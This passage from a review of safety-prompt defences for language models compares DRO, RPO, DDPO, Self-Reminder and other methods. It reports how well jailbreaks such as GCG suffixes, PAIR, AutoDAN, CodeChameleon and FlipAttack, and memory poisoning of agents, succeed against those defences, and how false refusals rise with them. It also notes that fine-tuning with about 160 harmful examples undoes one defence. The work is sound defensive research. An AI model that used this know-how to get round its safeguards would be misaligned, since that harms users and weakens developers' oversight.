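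CodeAttack remained the hardest attack to defend against. HARC lowered its success rate only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen2.5 7B, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 45.5% and 50.5%. Chua and colleagues explain that coupling can only strengthen a harm signal that already exists, and these prompts barely produce one. HARC reduced the rate more on Llama 3.1 70B, from 68.8% to 24.2%, and the other three attacks almost never worked on that model. Results on Qwen2.5 72B followed the same pattern.

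Chua and colleagues also checked the geometry in Mistral, Phi and Gemma models. Harmfulness and refusal separated in the replies of all five families, but in the prompt they separated more cleanly in some families than in others. None of the attacks was designed around HARC, so the results don't show how the method would hold up against an attacker who knows about it. Someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

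### Do safety prompts work through the refusal direction?

Zheng and colleagues found that safety prompts move the hidden states at the last input token towards refusal. The hidden states there seem to reflect mainly refusal, and perhaps some harmfulness, so this movement adds little to what the refusal counts already showed.

A direct test would measure how far a safety prompt moves hidden states along each direction at each position. The researcher would then cancel one of these shifts with the prompt in place, and separately add the same shift without the prompt. If cancelling the shift along the refusal direction removed the prompt's increase in refusals, and adding it reproduced the increase, the prompt would be working through that direction.

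No study seems to have changed a model's hidden states to test how a safety prompt raises refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth leave the mechanism to later work, but point to research on the refusal direction and to research suggesting that models infer a task from context. A system prompt could therefore work by changing which task the model infers, such as refusing, clarifying or offering a safe alternative.

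#### A prompt that lowers refusals

The closest experiment concerns a prompt with the opposite effect. *Risk and Refusal* tested guidance from clinicians on how to respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, which moved hidden states away from refusal. The researchers measured the average size g of that shift. They subtracted it from hidden states without the guidance, and added it back to hidden states with the guidance:

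$$h' = h - g\hat{r} \quad \text{(no guidance)}, \qquad h' = h + g\hat{r} \quad \text{(guidance)}$$

where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one. These are the percentages of posts that the models refused to engage with. The samples include every post that a model had originally refused, so the rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use.

| Model | Source of posts | No guidance | No guidance, shift subtracted | Guidance | Guidance, shift added back |
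|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Reddit | 35.3 | 15.2 | 1.7 | 10.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | SH-Detection | 37.4 | 16.3 | 18.5 | 47.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | X-Sensitive | 39.9 | 24.6 | 21.7 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reddit | 34.0 | 14.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SH-Detection | 29.6 | 16.9 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | X-Sensitive | 39.1 | 23.9 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

For Phi-4-mini on Reddit posts, the guidance lowered refusals by 33.6 points. Subtracting the shift reproduced 20.1 of those points (about 60%), but adding it back undid only 8.8 (about 26%). On the other two sets, adding it back raised refusals above the level without guidance. Random shifts of the same size did not reproduce this pattern, so movement along the refusal direction explains at least part of the effect in this model.

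The experiments on Llama 3.1 8B provide no such support. Subtracting the shift lowered refusals, but random shifts had similar effects, and adding the shift back to the guided model did not restore refusals.

Even in Phi-4-mini, the guidance changed the content of replies as well as the refusal rate. When the researchers restored some refusals on Reddit posts, a judge model flagged problems in 3.7% of replies, compared with 44.7% without guidance. A safety prompt might likewise change the content of answers through a mechanism that has little to do with refusal.

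#### A safety prompt after the direction is removed

Arditi and colleagues provide indirect evidence that safety prompts do not work only through the refusal direction. After they removed that direction from Llama 2, the model's default safety prompt still lowered the share of HarmBench requests that got a harmful reply, from 79.9% to 22.6% in the 7B model and from 62.9% to 4.4% in the 70B model. In Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal, adding the prompt raised the share from 74.8% to 79.2%.

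In Llama 2, then, the prompt seems to work through something other than the removed direction. This could be a neighbouring refusal direction, since models can have several. The measure counts harmful replies, so it can't show whether the prompt restored refusals or made the replies harmless in some other way.

The words about safety may not be the main reason either. When Arditi and colleagues gave Qwen models the Llama 2 prompt, the rate of harmful replies did not change significantly. Across twelve varied system prompts on the altered 7B models, the rate of harmful replies averaged 30.0% for Llama 2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% for Qwen (standard deviation 5.9 points). Llama 2 may respond more to system prompts in general, so a test of how safety prompts work would need neutral prompts and more than one family of models.

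## Experiments that optimise the safety prompt

If a change in the hidden states accompanies refusal, researchers can search for a prompt that produces that change. Zheng and colleagues did this with Directed Representation Optimization (DRO). They had found that written safety prompts tend to move both harmful and harmless requests towards refusal. DRO trains a prompt to move harmful requests towards refusal and harmless ones away from it.

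### From words to trainable vectors

Before the first layer, a model converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. A written prompt can use only the embeddings of tokens in the model's vocabulary. A continuous prompt has no such limit. Its vectors can take any values, and training adjusts them while the model's weights stay fixed. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) writes the model's input as

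$$[P;\, E_x]$$

where E_x holds the embeddings of the conversation and P is a matrix with one trainable row for each position in the prompt. DRO starts P at the embeddings of a written safety prompt, so before training the continuous prompt has exactly the same effect as the written one.

### How DRO trains the prompt

Zheng and colleagues first define a low-dimensional space using the same PCA of their 200 matched questions as in their plots, but they keep four components instead of two. The refusal direction was close to zero along the third and fourth, so they saw no reason to add more.

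Next they fit the refusal direction w_r in this space, again by logistic regression on the observed refusal rates. This gives each hidden state x a refusal logit f_r(x). They then keep w_r and the projection g onto the four components fixed.

The prompt's vectors then become trainable. Let x₀ be a request's hidden state with the original prompt and x_θ its hidden state with the current version. The refusal loss depends on how far the logit has moved:

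$$\Delta_r = f_r(x_\theta) - f_r(x_0) = w_r^{\top}\,[g(x_\theta) - g(x_0)]$$

$$L_r = -\,l \log \sigma(\Delta_r) - (1 - l)\log(1 - \sigma(\Delta_r))$$

Here l is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns a logit into a probability. The loss falls when the representation of a harmful request moves along the refusal direction and when that of a harmless one moves against it.

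Suppose, in two dimensions, that the refusal direction is (1.5, −0.5) and that the new prompt shifts a request by (0.8, −0.4). The logit rises by

$$1.5 \times 0.8 + (-0.5) \times (-0.4) = 1.4$$

and σ(1.4) is 0.802. If the request is harmful, the loss is −log 0.802, or about 0.22. If it is harmless, the loss is −log 0.198, or about 1.62. With no movement, the loss is 0.69 in either case.

A prompt that moved both kinds of request this way would have an average loss of 0.92, which is worse than leaving them where they were. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, shifting every logit by the same amount cannot lower the refusal loss. To lower it, the prompt must shift the logits of the two groups differently.

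The loss measures movement from the starting point, not the probability of refusal, so a harmful request that the model always refuses gets the same push as one that it usually answers.

#### The other two terms

The harmfulness loss, L_h, has the same form but uses a logistic regression fitted to the labels "harmful" and "harmless". It decreases as harmful requests move further to the harmful side and harmless requests move further to the harmless side. Zheng and colleagues included it to maintain the model's ability to distinguish the two groups.

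Both losses look at only four dimensions, out of the thousands in a hidden state. Training could therefore scramble everything else the hidden state carries about the request without raising either loss. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues penalise movement in all the other dimensions. If the columns of V are the four components, one can choose further directions U, at right angles to these and to one another, that cover the rest of the space. The squared length of any movement then splits into two parts:

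$$\|x_\theta - x_0\|^2 = \|V^{\top}(x_\theta - x_0)\|^2 + \|U^{\top}(x_\theta - x_0)\|^2$$

The first part is the movement that the losses are meant to cause, so the penalty applies only to the second:

$$L_U = \frac{\|U^{\top}(x_\theta - x_0)\|^2}{n}$$

where n is the number of dimensions in the hidden state. The full objective is

$$L = L_r + L_h + 0.001\,L_U$$

None of these terms involves the text of a reply. The top-layer hidden state at the last input token directly determines only the first token of the reply. If DRO changes the rest of the reply, it must do so through that first token or through changes the new prompt causes in lower layers.

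### Results on harmful and harmless requests

Zheng and colleagues optimised each of their three written prompts separately for each of eight models. These are the averages for the Llama 2 prompt, in percentages. "Prompt tuning" is a more conventional way to train a continuous prompt.

| Condition | Compliance, AdvBench | Compliance, MaliciousInstruct | Win rate, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 49.4 | 46.9 | 65.9 |
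| Written prompt | 10.3 | 9.8 | 62.5 |
| Prompt tuning | 6.8 | 5.0 | 56.3 |
| DRO | 1.4 | 1.6 | 63.5 |
| DRO without the penalty | 1.0 | 1.5 | 52.6 |

On 100 new harmless questions, DRO also lowered false refusals from 7.1% to 2.0%. Most of that improvement came from the two models with the most safety training. Llama 2's false refusals fell from 19% to 5%, and Code Llama's from 22% to 7%. Both rates were still slightly higher than without any safety prompt, when they were 1% and 3%.

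Both kinds of error fell, which written prompts rarely achieve. Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest judging optimised prompts by discriminability (d′), the response criterion (c) and how well the model chooses among other responses, such as a safe alternative. If the average rates on AdvBench and the new harmless questions are treated as coming from one model, d′ rises from about 2.7 with the written prompt to 4.3 with DRO, while c barely changes, from 0.10 to −0.07. This is the pattern one would want from a better prompt, although the estimate is rough, and the harmful requests were commands while the harmless ones were "How to" questions.

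However, Zheng and colleagues collected the new harmless questions in the same way as the training questions, so the new ones were just as easy. The low false refusal rate may not hold on a harder test such as XSTest.

The small gain on AlpacaEval comes almost entirely from Llama 2, whose win rate rose from 47% to 54%. The average for the other seven models hardly changed. Without the penalty on other dimensions, Mistral 7B v0.1's win rate fell from 60% to 34%, so the penalty has a large effect despite its very small weight.

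The claim that DRO preserves general performance holds less well for the other two prompts:

| Written prompt | AdvBench compliance, written | AdvBench compliance, DRO | AlpacaEval win rate, written | AlpacaEval win rate, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 10.3 | 1.4 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| Mistral | 13.5 | 2.1 | 63.0 | 61.8 |
| Short | 19.1 | 2.5 | 62.6 | 59.6 |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the short prompt's weaker results to its length, since a shorter prompt has fewer parameters to train.

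#### Which loss does the work

When Zheng and colleagues removed the refusal loss and kept the harmfulness loss, average compliance on AdvBench was 10.0%, about the same as with the written prompt. Training a prompt to push harmful requests further to the harmful side barely changed how often the models refused them. This fits Zhao and colleagues' later finding that harmfulness and refusal have different directions.

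Removing the harmfulness loss instead gave 0.5% compliance, slightly better than the full method. With the short prompt, however, removing it raised compliance from 2.5% to 6.1%. More than half of that increase came from Mistral 7B v0.1, which went from 11% to 28%. The harmfulness loss seems to help only when the starting prompt is weak.

Plots of the trained prompts show new harmful requests moving further along the refusal direction and new harmless ones moving against it. This is better evidence for the direction's role in refusal than the plots of written prompts, because Zheng and colleagues chose the movement in advance and the change in refusals followed. It still doesn't isolate the direction's effect, because a prompt trained to cause this movement can also change other parts of the model's computation.

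### Ordinary prompt tuning

The usual way to train a continuous prompt is to show the model examples of good replies and raise their probability. For their baseline, Zheng and colleagues used the same 200 questions and the same starting prompts as for DRO. The examples were the replies that each model had already written in the earlier experiments. Refusals of harmful questions and helpful answers to harmless ones counted as good, and the rest as bad. The loss was

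$$L = -\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{good } r} \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_i \log p_i \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{bad } r} \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_i \log(1 - p_i)$$

where |r| is the length of reply r and p_i is the probability that the model gives to its i-th token. The second term makes bad replies less likely, and Zheng and colleagues found it essential.

The resulting prompts were safer than the written ones on average but made the models less useful. The loss was largest for Llama 2, whose AlpacaEval win rate fell from 47% to 37% with the full prompt and from 53% to 18% with the short one.

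The training data may explain some of Llama 2's other results. The model had never complied with a harmful question, so with the full prompt all 166 of its bad examples were false refusals. The second term of the loss therefore only discouraged refusing. After training, Llama 2 complied with 3% of AdvBench requests, up from 0%, and with 27% when Zheng and colleagues attached adversarial suffixes.

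The prompt-tuning baseline had no counterpart to DRO's penalty. Zheng and colleagues point out that conventional training would need general instructions mixed in to preserve the model's other abilities, but their baseline's training data included none. The comparison therefore shows that DRO makes better use of 200 questions, but not that it would beat prompt tuning with plenty of data.

Researchers still use ordinary prompt tuning for safety. *Patching LLM Like Software* describes a vendor that corrects a released model by sending customers a small continuous prompt, which is trained to make the model imitate a safer one. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) trains such prompts to reproduce the effect of a separate guard model, so that a phone or similar device doesn't have to run the guard model alongside the main one.

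### What happens with unmatched training data

Zheng and colleagues also tested how much DRO depends on their matched questions. They replaced the 100 harmful questions with 100 AdvBench commands and kept the harmless "How to" questions, so the two groups differed in form as well as in harmfulness.

Average compliance on MaliciousInstruct stayed at 1.6%, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 63.5% to 59.0%. Code Llama's win rate fell from 51% to 37%. Testing only harmful requests would have missed this decline. It likely occurred because the fitted directions partly represented the difference between commands and questions. A prompt trained on such directions would push ordinary commands towards refusal, or at least disturb how the model handles them.

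Zheng and colleagues also varied the safety prompts used to fit the space. When they fitted it with the Llama 2 prompt alone and then optimised the short prompt, compliance on MaliciousInstruct was 4.1%. It was 2.3% when they fitted the space with all three prompts, and 18.3% for the short prompt before optimisation. The method can apparently find a useful refusal direction from a single safety prompt, although several work better.

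### The test on transferred suffixes

To test the safety prompts against jailbreaks, Zheng and colleagues attached adversarial suffixes made with GCG to the AdvBench requests. Average compliance was 54.1% without a safety prompt, 13.3% with the human-written Llama 2 prompt, 9.4% after prompt tuning and 3.1% after DRO.

The search that produced the suffixes ran on Llama 2 alone and took no account of the DRO prompts, so the attack was not adaptive. The suffixes were also weak. Without a safety prompt, they raised average compliance only from 49.4% to 54.1%, and they got Llama 2 itself to comply with just 2% of requests. For most of the models, the test was therefore not much harder than the plain requests, and the low compliance rate after DRO is little evidence of resistance to jailbreaks.

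### Robust Prompt Optimization

DRO never sees a jailbreak during training. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, put the attacker into the training itself. Their method, RPO, searches for a short piece of defensive text that makes a model refuse even when the request contains a jailbreak. In simplified form, the objective is

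$$\min_{p}\; L_{\text{safe}}(A^{*}(x),\, p), \qquad A^{*} = \arg\min_{A}\; L_{\text{adv}}(A(x),\, p)$$

where x is a harmful request, p is the defensive text and A is a jailbreak applied to the request. L_adv is low when a harmful answer is likely, and L_safe is low when a refusal is likely. The attacker picks the jailbreak that works best against the current text, and the defender changes the text to restore the refusal.

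Zhou and colleagues ran this search on Llama 2 7B with 25 harmful instructions from AdvBench and a 20-token defensive text. The jailbreaks were GCG suffixes, PAIR rewrites and hand-written templates. At each step, the algorithm used gradients to find replacement tokens for the defensive text that were likely to increase the probability of refusal, tried a sample of them and kept the best. Every 50 steps, it also generated new GCG and PAIR attacks against the current defensive text and kept the strongest attack on each instruction. After 500 steps, the text could be appended to every user message as part of the system prompt.

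The search resembles GCG, but its goal is to make the model refuse harmful requests rather than comply with them. Zhou and colleagues report that it takes about an eighth as much computation as optimising a GCG suffix, because models already tend to refuse such requests.

#### Results on two benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues tested the text on HarmBench and on JailbreakBench, a benchmark of 100 harmful behaviours with standard attacks. The table gives attack success rates without and with RPO, in percentages:

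| Model | PAIR, JailbreakBench | PAIR, HarmBench | Six attacks, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 82 → 16 | 50.3 → 32.5 | 48.0 → 29.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4 → 0 | 9.4 → 5.0 | 9.7 → 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 → 6 | 36.3 → 29.4 | 27.2 → 18.5 |
| GPT-4 | 50 → 6 | 33.8 → 31.2 | 19.2 → 15.7 |

RPO looked like a nearly complete defence on JailbreakBench, even though the search had used neither GPT model. In HarmBench, however, it prevented less than a tenth of the successful PAIR attacks on the same GPT-4 model. Unfamiliar attacks can't explain the difference, because PAIR was one of the three kinds in the search. Zhou and colleagues point to HarmBench's wider range of requests, which includes copyright infringement. The benchmarks also judge success differently.

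RPO also did little against hand-written jailbreaks on weaker models. On JailbreakBench, these jailbreaks succeeded against Vicuna 79% of the time without RPO and 70% of the time with it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna has too little safety training for RPO's text to build on.

The RPO paper includes an adaptive test, in which the attacker optimised against the finished safety prompt. On Vicuna, this raised PAIR's success rate from 16% to 20% and GCG's from 0% to 1%. On Llama 2, both stayed at 0%. RPO had been trained against these two kinds of attack, and later, stronger attacks broke the defence.

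#### Side effects and the theoretical guarantee

RPO lowered scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, from 6.57 to 5.96 for Vicuna and from 9.32 to 9.20 for GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues observed no unnecessary refusals, but models sometimes mentioned RPO's strange text in their replies, mostly when requests were short. The researchers suggest adding RPO only to longer messages, since strong jailbreaks tend to be long.

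They also offer a theoretical guarantee that the method improves robustness. For known attacks on the same requests, the guarantee amounts to the claim that the best defensive text can't be worse than none. It doesn't establish how much that text helps or whether a greedy search will find it. The theorem for unknown attacks is harder to interpret because its lower bound, as printed, rises with the chance that the new attacker is stronger than the one used in training, while the accompanying text concludes that such an attacker may weaken the defence.

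### Prompts that depend on the request

DRO and RPO each produce one prompt for all requests, but several later methods adjust the prompt to each request. *Sysformer* (2025) attaches a trainable module that rewrites the system prompt's representation based on the user's message. Much like DRO, it mainly reduced false refusals in models with safety training and mainly raised refusals of harmful requests in the others.

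Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, insert a vector inside the model instead of at its input. Their method, DDPO, finds the layer where the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests are least similar, which was usually 62% to 81% of the way through the model. A small two-layer neural network takes the last input token's hidden state at that layer and produces one new vector. The later layers process that vector as if it were the hidden state of one more token. Obidov and colleagues train only this network, so that the model gives a fixed refusal to harmful requests and a helpful answer to harmless ones.

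They compared DDPO with their own runs of DRO and RPO on five models, using nine kinds of harmful input, including plain requests. The harmless requests were chosen to sound harmful, like one from a student who "bombed" a test. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | RPO | DRO | DDPO | Harmless answered, no defence | RPO | DRO | DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
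| Llama 3 8B | 6.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 94.5 | 70.6 | 92.4 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5 | 58.0 | 40.1 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 97.6 | 95.4 | 94.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.4 | 3.0 | 16.2 | 0.7 | 90.9 | 11.8 | 85.4 | 95.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.6 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 76.2 | 93.2 |
| OpenChat-3.5-1210 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 62.9 | 1.0 | 96.5 | 89.2 | 98.0 | 95.6 |

DRO looks far weaker in Obidov and colleagues' tests than in its original ones. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, OpenChat-3.5-1210 complied with 1% of plain AdvBench requests after DRO. Obidov and colleagues report 24% on plain harmful requests from a wider set of benchmarks, and 58% with GCG suffixes.

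Harder requests and attacks might explain that, but so might differences in how they ran the older methods. They report that RPO reduced Vicuna 13B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 54.7% to 26.0%, which is close to guessing among four options. Zhou and colleagues had reported a fall from 50% to 49% for the same model. A fall to 26.0% means the defensive text was probably not working as its designers intended, so the figures for RPO and DRO are a doubtful guide to either method.

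Obidov and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between DDPO and a fixed version of it, which uses one vector for every request, trained on the same data and inserted at the same layer. On OpenChat-3.5-1210, attacks succeeded 79.3% of the time with the fixed vector and 1.0% with DDPO, so most of DDPO's effect comes from adapting the vector to the request. This result may not extend to other fixed prompts, such as DRO's, whose dozens of vectors have far more room to encode instructions.

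DDPO works much like a harmfulness probe whose output can trigger a refusal, so it could fail as probes do, for instance on harmful requests phrased differently from those in training. However, it generalised to seven kinds of input absent from its training data, which had only GCG suffixes and hand-written jailbreaks. Obidov and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's weights, but they describe no attack optimised against the trained network.

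### Strengthening an instruction without a refusal direction

*The Safety Operator* has the same goal as DRO but does not use a refusal direction. It amplifies whatever effect the safety instruction already has on harmful requests and suppresses that effect on harmless ones.

To measure the effect, the researchers compare the activation at the last token just before a layer's feedforward block (the part that processes each token separately) with and without the instruction. Call these A_safe and A_clean. Their measure is

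$$\lambda = \frac{A_{\text{safe}} \cdot A_{\text{clean}}}{\|A_{\text{clean}}\|^2}$$

If the instruction doesn't change the activation, λ is 1. If A_clean is (2, 0) and A_safe is (2.4, 1), then λ is 4.8/4 = 1.2. The change in the second coordinate doesn't affect λ, so λ may not reflect an effect at right angles to the original activation. The researchers note that the two activations stay closely aligned in practice.

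Training then minimises

$$L = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\,(-\lambda^2) \;+\; \rho \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\,(1 - \lambda^2)^2$$

The first term raises λ for harmful requests, and the second keeps it near 1 for harmless ones. The weight ρ sets the balance between the two terms, so a developer who is more concerned about false refusals can choose a larger ρ. DRO as published has no such setting.

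The main experiments used Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and 300 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The starting instruction was a single sentence asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless and to refuse dangerous requests. Adding it lowered the attack success rate from 26.5% to 13.8% and raised false refusals from 11.6% to 19.6%. The signal detection measure d′, which tracks how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests, rose only from 1.82 to 1.95, while c, its bias against refusing, fell from 0.28 to −0.12. The written safety prompt therefore mostly made this newer model more willing to refuse.

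Varying ρ produced different trade-offs between the two errors, and some of the trained prompts reduced both compared with the original instruction, including on held-out requests. The researchers left a comparison with DRO, RPO and similar methods for later work.

### Access, cost and readability

These methods suit different users, because they need different kinds of access to the model:

| Method | Needed to create the prompt | Needed to use it | Reported resources | Can a person read it? |
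|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | Gradients | A model that accepts vectors as input | Three V100 GPUs, 5 passes over the data | No |
| DRO | Gradients and hidden states | A model that accepts vectors as input | Two V100 GPUs, 160 training steps | No |
| RPO | Gradients from one open model | Ordinary text input | A few hours of search, 20 extra tokens per message | Real tokens, but no clear meaning |
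| DDPO | Gradients and hidden states | Control over an inner layer | Two A100 GPUs, plus a small network that runs once per request | No |

A customer who can reach a model only through a company's text interface can't use DRO or DDPO, though the company can. RPO produces text, so it can be used through such an interface, which is how Zhou and colleagues tested it on GPT-4. A continuous prompt also works only with the model it was trained for, so a developer who switches models has to train it again, while a written prompt needs at most some editing.

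Continuous prompts are hard to inspect because the words nearest to their vectors evidently don't show what the prompts do. Zheng and colleagues tried to translate theirs back into words by finding the nearest token to each trained vector. For 18 of the 24 prompts, this returned the original written prompt exactly, even though training had changed the model's behaviour. In one of the other six, for Mistral 7B v0.2, the translation included an instruction that answers "should have include any harmful" content, yet with the trained prompt the model complied with only 1% of AdvBench requests.

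Other continuous prompts end up far from the embeddings of real words. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) trains a few vectors to place in front of the input, and the trained vectors are about a hundred times as large as the vocabulary's embeddings. The researchers conclude that finding real tokens that would protect a model as well is almost impossible.

#### Optimised prompts in plain language

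An operator who wants to check a prompt before using it needs one written in ordinary sentences. *The Safety Operator* includes a variant that starts from human-written text and scores each change for readability as well as safety. This variant produces fairly fluent English but still requires the model's gradients. *Defensive Prompt Patch* (2024) combines gradient information with a language model that revises a readable draft.

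*AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) optimises the prompt using only the model's replies, so it works with closed models such as GPT-4o. It deals with prompt injection in automated grading, where students hide instructions in an assignment to get a higher mark. Two language model processes take turns, one improving the attacks and the other improving the prompt that detects them. After each round, a model reads the errors, writes advice on what to change and edits the prompt to follow it.

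Liu and colleagues tested the final detection prompts on real student submissions, 143 with successful injections and 100 without. The prompts detected 20 percentage points more of the attacks than the previous best method, but correctly passed 2 points less of the honest work. Unlike most test sets, this one contains attacks by people who had a reason to succeed, but the students wrote them before this defence existed.

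*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a defence that learns to rewrite incoming prompts and keeps updating while an attacker refines a jailbreak. In tests on GPT-4, OLMo 2 and Llama 3, it did better against five such attacks than five existing defences based on rewriting. Operators would have to keep training the defence during use, whereas most of the other methods produce a prompt once and leave it fixed.

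## Tests with fixed and adaptive attacks

Fixed attack sets make safety prompts easy to compare, but they can't measure how well a prompt resists a person who adapts their attacks to it.

### Why a fixed set says nothing about the worst case

Let s(a, x) be 1 if attack a makes a protected model comply with harmful request x, and 0 otherwise. With n requests and a fixed set S of attacks, the attack success rate is

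$$R_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{n\,|S|}\sum_{x}\sum_{a \in S} s(a, x)$$

An attacker who can choose freely from the set A of all possible attacks, and pick a different one for each request, achieves

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\max_{a \in A} s(a, x)$$

The best attack on a request does at least as well as the average attack in S, so the worst-case rate can't be lower than the fixed-set rate. It can be as high as 100% even when the fixed-set rate is 0%.

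Testing a safety prompt on a larger fixed set of attacks still doesn't show how well it resists other attacks, which an attacker is free to use. If none of 1,000 attacks drawn at random from a big collection succeeds, a tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the collection would, but that estimate applies only to the collection.

Repetition also helps the attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

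$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With p = 0.2% and 800 attempts, this is about 80%. An attacker who learns from failures should do better still.

An adaptive test searches for the most successful attack instead of averaging over a fixed list of attacks. It can still miss the best attack, so it can prove that a defence is weak but not that it is strong. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that an evaluation should try as hard as possible to break the defence, and that the best result a defence can achieve is to withstand the attempt.

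The result of an adaptive test depends on what the attacker is allowed to know, what queries it can make, and how much computing power it can use. An attacker may have the model's weights and be able to compute gradients, may see the replies along with the probabilities of possible outputs, or may see only the text of the replies. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn how it works. Nasr and colleagues make this assumption and also give their attackers ample computing power.

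### Hand-written reminders against published attacks

Yueqi Xie and colleagues introduced Self-Reminder, one of the earliest prompt-based defences against jailbreaks, in 2023. It puts one reminder before the user's request and another after it. The template reproduced in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tells the model to be "a responsible ChatGPT" and not to generate harmful or misleading content. Researchers still use Self-Reminder as a baseline, including on models unrelated to ChatGPT.

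Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, tested Self-Reminder and RPO, the optimised defensive text of Zhou and colleagues, along with other defences. They applied nine published attacks to AdvBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B, and measured false refusals on XSTest for that model and for Qwen3.5-4B. All figures are percentages:

| Defence | Mean success of nine attacks, Llama | Most successful attack, Llama | False refusals, Llama | False refusals, Qwen |
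|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 76 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4 | 20 | 22.0 | 4.8 |
| RPO | 10.0 | 64 | 57.2 | 16.0 |

A few hand-written sentences outperformed the optimised text on every measure here. They prevented about four fifths of the successful attacks, though they nearly tripled false refusals on Llama.

The second column matters more when an attacker can choose which attack to use. RPO reduced the success rate of four of the nine attacks to zero, but AutoDAN, which generates readable jailbreaks automatically, still worked 64% of the time. An attacker who knew this would use AutoDAN, so the 10% average would be irrelevant. The nine attacks are also general methods, and one designed to get past a reminder could succeed against Self-Reminder more than 20% of the time.

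On XSTest's harmful requests, which contain no jailbreak, Llama's rate of harmful replies was 2.5% without Self-Reminder and 2.0% with it. Mia and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a defence by what it adds to a model's own safety training. Self-Reminder added almost nothing here, as Llama's low initial rate left little room for improvement.

#### Safe answers from unsafe agents

Mia and colleagues also attacked an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B and examined its intermediate steps as well as its final reply. When an attack planted malicious content in the agent's memory, Self-Reminder lowered the share of harmful final replies from 17.3% to 5.8%, but about 93% of the memory was unsafe with or without the reminder. Under an attack on the planning stage, 91.5% of plans were unsafe without the reminder and 89.4% with it.

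The percentages imply only 52 test cases, so the fall from 17.3% to 5.8% is a change from nine harmful replies to three. It is clearer that the memory and plans did not change. A test that scored only the final reply would have missed most of the damage, which matters for an agent that can act on a plan before it writes an answer.

#### A plain safety prompt

A reminder on both sides of the request isn't the usual form of a safety prompt. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, used the ordinary kind as a baseline, a short system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful, illegal or unethical requests. They tested it on AdvBench requests that four published methods had disguised. The table gives attack success rates without and with the prompt, in percentages, as judged by GPT-4o mini:

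| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 14.6 → 10.7 | 28.0 → 22.5 | 25.7 → 21.3 |
| CodeChameleon (disguise as code) | 57.0 → 57.0 | 58.0 → 56.8 | 5.1 → 4.9 |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting and nested scenarios) | 27.0 → 25.4 | 20.7 → 19.3 | 28.5 → 26.7 |
| FlipAttack (scrambled text) | 30.4 → 28.3 | 45.0 → 29.1 | 10.3 → 9.7 |

The safety prompt reduced average compliance with the disguised requests only from 29.2% to 26.0%, and nearly half of that drop came from FlipAttack on Llama. None of the three models complied with any undisguised request even without a safety prompt, so a test using only undisguised requests would have shown no benefit from the prompt.

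Mia and colleagues also tested two of these attacks on the same Llama model, and found that Self-Reminder cut the success rate of CodeChameleon from 62% to 18% and of DeepInception from 42% to 8%. Self-Reminder repeats its instruction after the attack, close to where the model starts its reply, which may explain some of the difference. The two studies also used different judges and probably different samples of requests, so only a direct comparison could test this explanation.

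Hu and Hooi also list a baseline called Self-Reminder, but in their version the model comments on its earlier replies and adds the comments to later prompts, so the results for that baseline are not evidence about the original method.

### Measuring robustness as a drop from the baseline

A success rate under attack mixes two things, how often the model fails anyway and how much the attack adds. The MLCommons benchmark separates them. Maple and colleagues send each model a harmful request in plain form and again in disguised form, and define the Resilience Gap as

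$$RG = N_{\text{plain}} - N_{\text{attack}}$$

where N is the share of replies that do not violate the benchmark's safety standard. A gap of zero means that the attacks made no measurable difference.

The first full results, from October 2026, cover eight open-weight models, 264 requests and eleven attacks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Maple and colleagues chose requests that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely, so the 11.08% doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary requests.

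Results for individual hazards show why the gap needs to be read together with the two rates behind it:

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain (%) | Unsafe, attacked (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |
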